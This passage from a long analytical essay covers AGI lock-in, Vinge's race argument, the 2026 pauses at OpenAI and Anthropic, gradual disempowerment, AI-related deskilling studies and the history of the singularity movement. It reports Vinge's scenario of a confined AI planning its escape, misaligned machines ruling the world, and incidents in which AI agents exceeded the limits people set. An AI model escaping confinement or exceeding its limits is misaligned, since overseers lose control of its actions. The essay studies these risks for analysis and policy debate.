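For years the third and fourth premises had little detailed support. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, admitted in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) made the case much more carefully. It argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. It doesn't claim that anyone is likely to build one. It defines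 AGI as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, so the argument doesn't require superintelligence.

According to *What is lock-in*, Riedel had earlier defined lock-in using Bostrom's idea of a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. If AGI runs the singleton and its values never change, those values are locked in. The 2023 paper uses a broader definition, under which a feature of the future is locked in at some date if its long-run outcome was really uncertain before that date and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction counts under this definition, even with no ruling agency.

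### What it takes to last a thousand years

Suppose that an order has the same chance p of being overthrown each year. Its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)^n.

| Yearly chance of overthrow | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 | practically no chance |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | practically no chance |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | about 1 in 22,000 |
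| 0.000001% | almost certain | 99.999% | 99% |

A government with a 1% risk of collapse each year would seem very secure to the people living under it, yet it has almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. For a 99% chance of lasting that long, it would have to cut the yearly risk a thousandfold, to 0.001%. Even then, it would almost certainly collapse within a million years.

The risk could fall over time, however. Suppose it starts at 1% a year but halves every ten years as the rulers automate the army, then the police, then the power stations. The yearly risks then add up to only about 20%, and the order has about an 82% chance of lasting for ever. Finnveden and colleagues describe a similar process, in which a ruler could begin by securing the order for a few decades and use that time to secure it for a few centuries. In that case, the future may become fixed gradually rather than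 on a particular day.

Natural disasters also limit how long civilisation is likely to last. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate that such disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years is 37%. Finnveden and colleagues expect machines to do better, because the worst asteroids and volcanoes kill mainly by filling the air with dust and stopping plants from growing, and machines that ran on nuclear power would not need plants.

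### Copying goals without error

Human institutions change partly because each generation has to learn their purposes from the last. Writing helps, but readers can't question writers who have died. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology has created, for example. A future institution could instead store a whole AI mind that understood the institution's goals in detail, and start up a fresh copy whenever a hard case arose.

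Keeping the stored copy of the goals accurate is the easiest part. Suppose each copy of a digit has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong when a computer next checks it. With a majority vote among independent copies, the chance of a wrong result is about 1 in 330,000 for three copies and about 1 in 30 billion for seven. The chance falls exponentially as the number of copies rises, and engineers already have codes that achieve the same reliability with much less storage. If the copies are in many places, a fire or an earthquake can destroy only a few of them, and a computer can replace those from the rest. Losing the goals altogether would take a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack.

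### Why regimes have fallen so far

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a world institution run by AI could escape four things that have brought down governments or changed their values: foreigners, death, new technology and rebellion.

A group that ruled the world with superintelligent machines would have no foreign enemies, at least on Earth. Its machines would not die of old age, although this may matter less than it seems. An analysis by Sandberg suggests that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. New technologies have often favoured new values, as farming favoured hierarchy, but this happened among groups of roughly comparable strength. A group with no serious rivals could adopt a new technology and keep its old values.

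Rebellion is the most important of the four, because it is how people have most often removed a ruler against his will. Coups succeed when soldiers join them or refuse to stop them. If AI systems commanded the army, generated the electricity and made the spare parts, people could no longer bring down the regime by refusing to work. This answers Benford, but it depends on AI doing all the essential physical work. That would take a very large number of capable robots, and today's robots are far from that.

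The regime would also have to stop people from building weapons or a rival institution. In the extreme case, a separate AI system could watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a rough estimate of the human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. There were also only enough chips for a few million such systems. If the price fell a thousandfold, the surveillance would cost less than 1% of that output. In the past, computing became between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade, so such surveillance could become affordable within a few decades even without an intelligence explosion.

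### Rivals only months apart

The most obvious objection is that nobody may ever gain a decisive advantage. If several groups have machines of similar strength, each can resist the others. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says that the leading American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Open models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026.

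A lead of four months would matter more if progress sped up. When capability doubles every four months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as those of a rival four months behind. When it doubles every three weeks, as in the tenth doubling of the earlier example with r = 1.5, four months contain almost six doublings, and the leader is more than 50 times ahead. But rivals can shorten the lead by stealing software or copying good ideas. It is also unclear whether being 50 times ahead in AI would be enough to disarm a country with nuclear missiles, which needs only a few of them to work.

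Rivals could also create a lasting order together. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that countries that don't trust each other might design AI systems to carry out a compromise between them and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Countries can change their minds about an ordinary treaty, but this arrangement would bind both them and later generations. So a balance of power delays lock-in only as long as the powers prefer competing to making a permanent deal.

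### Goals that drift

An accurate copy of a goal is little use if the machine that reads it comes to interpret it differently. AI systems that act in the world have to keep learning, and new experience could change their goals if those goals are mixed up with the rest of what they know, as human values seem to be. In response, the institution could reset its systems often, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, or put hard decisions to a vote of many copies.

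Voting works well against random errors. If each of seven copies has a 1% chance of judging wrongly, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be wrong about once in three million decisions. But the copies start out identical, so an argument that misleads one may well mislead them all, in which case the chance of a wrong decision stays at 1% however many copies vote. Finnveden and colleagues therefore rely on resets and supervisors for shared errors. As a last resort, the institution could forbid its systems to consider disturbing ideas, or even stop all progress in philosophy and technology. That would protect its goals but might leave it unprepared for new problems, such as having to move off Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable.

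They are less sure of this part of the argument than of the parts about copying and defence, and admit they can't rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if it met no aliens. They are more confident in the weaker claim that there is at least a 20% chance this is feasible. These figures are judgements about a technology that doesn't exist, so they mainly show that the argument's advocates have serious doubts.

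If machines took control and their goals drifted a thousand years later, the future would no longer be fixed, but humans might have no more say in it than before. The same loss of control could follow if developers never learn to give machines the goals they intend, the problem behind Good's proviso about docility. Finnveden and colleagues expect that failure to end with misaligned machines ruling the world rather than a return to ordinary politics. If those machines killed everyone, the loss would be permanent even if their successors had different goals.

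### A stable order that leaves choices open

Stable systems could also protect people's freedom to change their minds. An institution might resist every source of change except a few that its founders approved, such as elections. It could permanently ban weapons of mass destruction and guarantee the right to vote, while leaving taxes, schools and most other matters to the voters. Such protection might even be necessary, because without it a society could fall to someone who wanted to lock in something terrible.

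Somebody would still have to decide who could vote and what the guarantee covered, and mistakes in those decisions could also be permanent. If a government in 1800 had been able to guarantee its form of elections forever, hardly any women there could vote today. The founders could let later generations amend the rules, but if they allowed every amendment, those generations could abolish the guarantee itself.

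Finnveden and colleagues accept that almost nobody may want to create an institution that they themselves could not change later. This is reassuring only for the people in charge, because a dictator who could change everything whenever he liked would still have taken that choice away from everyone else.

### Lock-in without an explosion

None of the four premises involves the speed of change. Suppose AI improves at a steady pace for a century, and governments gradually merge their armed forces into one automated system to prevent war, then find that nobody can overrule it. That would be lock-in without an intelligence explosion or an economic singularity.

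An explosion could also happen without lock-in. If five companies reached superintelligence in the same month, and governments still controlled the electricity and the chip factories, the change would be extremely fast but people could still redirect it. Speed can contribute to lock-in indirectly, by widening the leader's advantage and leaving less time to respond. An estimate of r is therefore relevant to the first premise and partly to the second, but it is not evidence about whether goals would last.

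### Vinge's argument from competition

If the four premises hold, the point of no return comes when somebody's rule becomes secure. The last real chance to prevent it could come earlier, as Kokotajlo warned, if competition leaves nobody able to stop building such machines.

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress toward superintelligence would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. He wrote that each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

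Vinge also thought that safeguards would fail. One proposal was to confine the machines and let people study their results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. For every 32 seconds that pass outside, the prisoner has a year to plan an escape. The other proposal was to build strict rules into the machine. Rules strict enough to work would make it less capable, so competition would favour machines without them.

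A simple example shows when competition has this effect. Two developers each choose to pause or race. The table shows one developer's gain, where c is its expected loss from a catastrophe if either races.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 6 | −c |
| Race | 10 − c | 3 − c |

If c is 2, racing is better whether the rival pauses (8 against 6) or races (1 against −2). This is the situation Vinge had in mind. If c is 8, racing is still better against a rival who races (−5 against −8), but pausing is better if the rival pauses (6 against 2). Each developer would stop if it could be sure that the other had stopped too. So Vinge was too quick to assume that deadly fear would change nothing. When developers are afraid enough, the main obstacle to pausing is a lack of trust rather than greed, and inspections can help build trust.

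Real rivals are rarely equal, and *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that allows for one rival being ahead. In three of the model's cases, both rivals race, both pause, or both want to pause but don't trust each other. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard uses the opportunity to catch up. According to the article, the fourth situation ends in the model if the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut off.

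Vinge thought it was already too late to decide whether the singularity would happen, but that people could still affect what kind it would be. "We are the initiators," he wrote, and he compared the singularity to an avalanche, which something small can set off. People could choose the initial conditions to make a kinder outcome more likely, although he admitted that it might not be clear which choices would help.

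### If the singularity never comes

Fourteen years later, in notes for a Long Now Foundation talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) considered the possibility that he was wrong. He still thought the singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but it might plausibly fail to happen because nobody ever worked out how to write the software. Large automation projects would then fail so badly that no amount of money could hide it. Demand for faster chips would disappear, and Moore's law would end before it reached any physical limit. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined people in 2040 still asking where the singularity was.

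One symptom he listed was that writing software would remain the work of software engineers. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, so that part of the scenario looks less likely than it did in 2007.

He then described three futures without a singularity. In the first, countries return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, and civilisation could be destroyed in a single afternoon. In the second, a golden age, the population falls peacefully and everybody becomes well off. In the third, which he called the Wheel of Time, disasters repeatedly bring civilisation down and survivors rebuild it. He feared this was much more plausible than the golden age. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007) summary of the talk, the heroes of such a world are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools.

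Avoiding the singularity would therefore not keep every choice open. A nuclear war could be as final as a machine takeover, and Vinge accepted that the worst of his cycles might kill everyone. He mainly recommended founding self-sufficient settlements away from Earth, since humanity has only one civilisation to experiment with. They would preserve what others had lost, as the Phoenicians did for the Greeks. Finnveden and colleagues similarly argue that a regime that wanted to rule for ever would have to stop people from leaving for space without permission, because a colony out of its reach could grow into a rival.

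### The pauses of 2026

In January 2026, Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The communication scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because companies pursue profit and regulations change what is profitable. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of inevitability makes the present course harder to challenge.

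Within the year, the two leading companies had each stopped or delayed something valuable.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
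| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI made its decisions after incidents and tests in which AI agents exceeded the limits people had set for them, while Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the first pause and reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and that the new security standards brought significant costs and delays. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives the length of the second pause. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Reuters reported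 the shelved release in September.

These decisions show that a company can stop, even in the middle of a race and with large sums at stake. They don't refute Vinge's claim that progress as a whole would continue, which it did. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic released new models on 9 November. The post also complains that outsiders can't check the delay, since only Anthropic knew when training was due to start. It accepts that there was some delay, because the company had mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

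### A delay longer than the lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called on the AI industry to slow down. Amodei argued that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster if researchers used the time well. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

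By his own figures, one company can't do this alone. If an American company is six to 12 months ahead of its Chinese rivals, a six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. A delay of one or two years would use up all of it and probably leave the company behind. Anthropic had said much the same in June. According to *What happens when AI no longer needs us to improve* (Babu, 2026), a pause by a single company would mostly change who was in front, and a useful pause would require several well-funded laboratories to agree on when it started, when it ended and who oversaw it.

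Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The governments that would have to enforce a slowdown were less willing. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article, reports that President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic. China had some reason to do so, because Amodei also wanted tighter controls on the chips it can buy. The two countries did agree to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is useful but doesn't slow AI development.

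In November Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic had already adopted a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work. Such a rule would set a minimum for what Ord calls the generation time, so it would rule out infinite growth in a finite time but not very fast growth.

Enforcing the rule would be difficult. According to The New Indian Express, the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have not given them the full access they promised,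 partly to protect trade secrets.

More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on the tools needed for a slowdown. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan think the government should start preparing now so that it has the option of slowing down. They favor measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

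Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support one that included everybody. Whether a pause is infeasible or only undesirable matters for reversibility. People who are declining a pause only because it is undesirable can still choose one, but if a pause is infeasible, they have already lost that choice, at least until somebody finds a way for rivals to check on one another.

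## Whether gradual dependence could close the way back

People could lose the power to change course even if no dominant power took over, if they gradually handed their work and decisions to machines for ordinary reasons such as cost. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen even if AI improved steadily, without an intelligence explosion, and no machine ever tried to seize power. Their argument depends on why governments and companies serve people.

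### Six premises

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly provide what people want, though nothing guarantees it. For example, people in rich countries can reliably buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it.
2. This happens partly because people steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, and partly because the systems can't run without people. A government that needs educated workers has a reason to build schools whoever wins the election.
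3. If machines replace people, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike does little harm to a company whose AI can do the strikers' jobs.
4. AI will also serve existing incentives that harm people. Media companies already test what keeps people watching, and AI could find their weaknesses faster.
5. Losses in one system spread to the others. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both politicians and public opinion.
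6. If the losses add up, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens. They might still vote, for example, while AI systems drafted, interpreted and enforced the laws.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. In the United States, workers earn about 60% of national income and consumers do about 70% of the spending, so companies need people both as staff and as customers. If machines did the work, companies could manage without staff, and people without wages would buy less. Companies would then have less reason to care what most people wanted.

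Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence for this premise comes from rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments need little tax from their citizens and can use this income to keep the elite and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich. Saudi Arabia's wealth makes it a useful example, because its citizens are mostly comfortable but have little say in how the country is run. Kulveit and colleagues call a loss of influence without poverty "relative disempowerment". In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet even their basic needs.

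The fifth premise matters because people might otherwise use one system to repair another. Suppose machines take most jobs and the government taxes the profits to give everyone an income. That would prevent poverty, but citizens would depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. If the government also regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they read and watched.

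### When reversal stops being merely costly

The premises describe a loss of influence, which people might later regain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it.

They would still have such means for most of the decline. A company that had replaced its accountants could hire accountants again, though it might have to train them first. A parliament could repeal a law that AI had drafted. These reversals would become harder as dependence grew, but somebody could still order them and expect other people to carry them out.

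Reversal becomes impossible during the stage described in the third premise, when machines replace the people who keep order and supply essentials such as food and electricity. After that, people can't force a change by refusing to work, just as they couldn't under a regime that AI keeps in power, and can only ask for one, which whoever controls the machines can refuse.

Kulveit and colleagues call the eventual loss "effectively irreversible", but they don't single out this step, and they leave the question of where any threshold lies to future research. Governments might also take the step gradually, automating one police unit or power station at a time, so it might have no clear date. If a few people still controlled the machines, humanity as a whole would not have lost control, although almost everyone alive would have. Whether that loss lasted would depend on the conditions for lock-in,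 such as whether the rulers' goals stayed the same.

### Property, votes and loyal machines

One objection is that people would still own the machines. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses companies that AI systems run for human owners, and points out that an owner has no natural reason to let the company's assets serve the AI's private goals. This fairly answers the fear that machines will end up owning everything, but many people own little besides their ability to work, so property would mainly protect those who already had some.

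Even large owners can lose influence when an economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite its strong starting position. The aristocrats lost power to other people, though, and many stayed rich, so the example shows relative disempowerment at most. Owners also need courts and police to enforce their claims, so their property is only as secure as the state. *How to Count AIs* accepts that safeguards against other kinds of disempowerment will have to be political.

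Votes are such a safeguard, and Norway is an encouraging case. It was a democracy long before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. This suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place beforehand. Norway is only a partial test, because the state still needs its citizens' work and taxes. *Position* argues for similar reasons that governments should pass a tax on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens.

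AI systems that reliably do what people want might not defend human interests either, because people want conflicting things. A company's AI would help it replace staff and lobby against regulation, and a government's AI would help it anticipate protests. Every system could follow its instructions while people as a whole lost influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a possible intermediate stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone even though the teams' work fits human values less well.

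Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this objection, since one of their proposals is to give people AI delegates to argue for their interests. This could help a great deal if the delegates were about as capable as the systems companies and governments use. But if capability depends on how much computing power someone can pay for, ordinary people's delegates would probably be weaker.

### Why electricity didn't have this effect

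Rich countries already depend completely on electricity. Without it, water pumps would stop within hours or days and many people would die, yet nobody thinks electricity has taken control of society. Giving it up would be extremely harmful, but people still decide how to generate it and what to use it for. Dependence alone is therefore not a loss of control, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the same point about dependence on AI.

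Kulveit and colleagues worry about dependence in the other direction, that of institutions on people. Electricity barely reduced this dependence, because factories with electric motors still needed workers and governments still needed those workers' taxes. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. The comparison with electricity holds fairly well while people still do most of the work, but it would fail if AI could do nearly all the other work too.

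Jedlička (2026) raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In practice people organise, and the mere expectation of powerful AI may provoke major conflict long before it arrives. He is right that resistance gets too little attention, and local campaigns have already stopped some data centres. But he overstates the case against Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss attempts to push back and why these might fail. Opposition also works best while the opponents can withhold something, such as their labour.

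### Doctors who had worked with AI

Taking work back from machines is harder if people can no longer do it well. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but the doctors had it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without AI in the three months after.

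The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate was still lower after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, thinks the heavier workload might explain the result (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, add that detection of advanced adenomas did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Advanced adenomas are often larger, though, so a less attentive doctor might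 still notice them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

In a later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away altogether. They counted polyps of at least 5 mm instead of adenomas, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

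| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. That is plausible, but the experienced group had only six doctors, and its confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible.

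Even with AI, the doctors in the Polish study found fewer adenomas than they had before they started using it. Either they had lost enough skill to outweigh the AI's help, or the patients and working conditions had changed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

### Practice and how to restore it

Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause and effect, but over much shorter periods. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people fraction problems, some with the help of GPT-5, and then removed the AI without warning. In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the others. The selection of participants may have exaggerated that gap, because AI could have helped weaker participants qualify. A second experiment with 667 people corrected this flaw and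 found a smaller gap, with 71% for people who had used AI and 77% for the others.

How people used the AI also mattered. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so part of the difference may come from differences between the people themselves. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice programmers, in which those with AI understood the code less well, especially if they used the AI passively.

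These experiments show what people fail to learn in one sitting, but they don't measure what experts lose over years. Earlier technology gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. But a pupil with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas AI can make that decision too. Pilots may be a closer comparison. Automation left their manual skills largely intact but made them worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next.

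*AI as Teammate* (2026) discusses several training problems and considers lost skill the easiest to fix, at least in principle, because people can start practising again. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) argues that better-designed assistants can keep some of that practice from being lost. Both remedies work best while experts are still available to teach. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take over, so experts could become scarce before the machines are ready. Once the last practitioners had retired, the skill would be as hard to recover as the tacit knowledge of bomb designers.

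### One date or a long slide

In a sudden takeover, there is a last day on which people can prevent it, even if nobody recognises that day at the time. In gradual disempowerment, the chance of changing course shrinks year by year. Suppose a reform to protect people's influence has a 90% chance of working today. In the sudden case, the chance stays at 90% for ten years and then drops to zero. In the gradual case, it falls by a tenth of its remaining value every year.

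| When people attempt the reform | Chance with a single point after 10 years | Chance on a slide |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 90% | 90% |
| After 5 years | 90% | 53% |
| After 9 years | 90% | 35% |
| After 11 years | 0% | 28% |
| After 20 years | 0% | 11% |

A government that knew it faced a single point of no return after ten years could safely spend nine years on research. Under the gradual decline, the same delay would more than halve its chance of success, but a late attempt could still work.

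Nobody knows when the point of no return would come. If it is equally likely to come at any time in the next 20 years, a reform attempted after five years has about a 68% chance of working, and one attempted after ten has a 45% chance. An unknown date therefore affects planning much as a slide does, since both favour an early start. The two risks call for different precautions, however. The most useful measures against a sudden takeover stop a dangerous system before anyone releases it. To guard against a slide, governments need to track slower changes, such as workers' share of income or the share of major company decisions that AI makes.

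The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes AI harms that slowly weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control in much the same way. Historians could date such a collapse, but the best time to prevent it would have been years earlier. A gradual decline could also have a hidden threshold if the losses reinforced one another strongly enough to follow the equation for tipping points.

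Acting early has drawbacks too. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because limits reduce AI's benefits, and the more benefits are lost, the harder companies will try to evade the limits. A country that limited AI on its own could also fall behind its rivals.

They think it is still possible to intervene, and current figures support them. American workers still earn most of the national income, and even in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, workers would earn 45% of it in 2030. Armies, police forces and power stations still need people. A law to preserve this reliance on people would be easier to pass now than later, because the people it protects can still refuse to work.

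## The singularity as a movement and as a religious idea

Most people who took up the idea of a singularity in the 1990s expected a single dramatic moment, unlike the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Some of them built a movement around that expectation. Critics have compared their belief to religious prophecy, which often foretells a day after which nobody can turn back.

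### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

The movement grew out of the Extropians, a group of technology enthusiasts, many of them libertarians, who hoped to overcome ageing and other limits of the human body. The Observer (1995) reported that they had their own T-shirts, vocabulary, greeting ("Upward and Outward!") and handshake, in which two people linked hands and reached up together. Some changed their names, including the philosopher Max More, originally Max O'Connor. The 1998 debate about whether people could understand superhuman minds took place partly on the Extropians email list.

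In 1991 an Extropian called Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. According to an entry on the Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky later asked him for ownership of the word to build a movement, and Plus agreed. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a Singularitarian as someone who wants technology to create greater-than-human intelligence and works to that end.

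Yudkowsky evidently foresaw the comparison with religion. He wrote that his principles were not articles of faith and that the singularity would be a natural event that people would cause by technical means. He added that anyone who identified it with Armageddon should use separate words for the two and preferably keep quiet about the link. Yet he named one principle "Apotheosis", which means becoming a god. It raises the possibility of endless life and growth for every human being, though he accepted that this might be unattainable, for instance if superintelligences had no reason to care about people.

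In the same year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He at first wanted to hasten the singularity, but within eight months he had begun to doubt that a highly intelligent machine would automatically be benevolent. He turned to the problem of how to build a benevolent one, which he called "Friendly AI". The institute held a Singularity Summit every year from 2006 to 2012 (*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*).

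### A university, a sale and a new name

Kurzweil's Singularity University opened in 2009 at a NASA research park in California, with money from Google and several entrepreneurs. Geraci (2010) reports in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate course. The course lasted nine weeks and used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. Executives could take a ten-day version to learn how new technologies might change their industries.

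In December 2012 Singularity University bought the Singularity Summit from the Singularity Institute, which agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse it with the university. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI (2013) gave two further reasons for the change. Researchers had said they might feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and the institute was turning towards technical research. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* had said that most of the money from the sale would go into a fund for a Friendly AI team. A month after announcing its new name, MIRI described its new website as reflecting a shift away from "movement-building".

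Researchers were also changing their vocabulary. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both at the institute, still used "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events. MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013) mentions that Bostrom was writing a scholarly book on machine superintelligence. In that book, *Superintelligence* (2014), he explained that he avoided "singularity" because people used it in too many senses and it had acquired utopian, almost millenarian associations. He wrote instead about a "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which might be slow, moderate or fast.

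"Takeoff" probably caught on because people can argue about its speed without agreeing on whether there will be a break in history. It also doesn't suggest that the change is irreversible, since an aircraft that takes off can land. The older word, "singularity", still has supporters, one of whom wrote Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* and has "singularitarian" on his business card.

### The form of a prophecy

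Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the best-known account of the resemblance in *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) and developed it in a book two years later. He finds four features of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books about AI:

1. The world is divided into two opposed parts.
2. People feel alienated in the world as it is.
3. A perfect new world will soon replace it.
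4. The inhabitants of the new world will have purified bodies.

In the ancient texts, the division is between good and evil, and God creates the new world. Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec instead divide mind from body in their books. The body learns slowly and then dies, so they propose copying the mind into a machine, a process called uploading. Moravec also expected future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them in great detail.

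*The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) compares Kurzweil with a modern prophet, the American evangelical writer Hal Lindsey. Lindsey's 1970 bestseller forecast the rapture, in which Christ takes believers up from the earth, followed by seven years of tribulation and a thousand years of peace.

| | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| When | Within about 40 years of Israel's founding in 1948 | 2045 |
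| Cause | God intervenes | Technology improves exponentially |
| Bodies | Believers receive new ones that never age | People merge with machines and decide how long to live |
| Who benefits | Those who believe in Christ | No test of belief |
| Final state | A new heaven and earth | Intelligence spreads through the universe |

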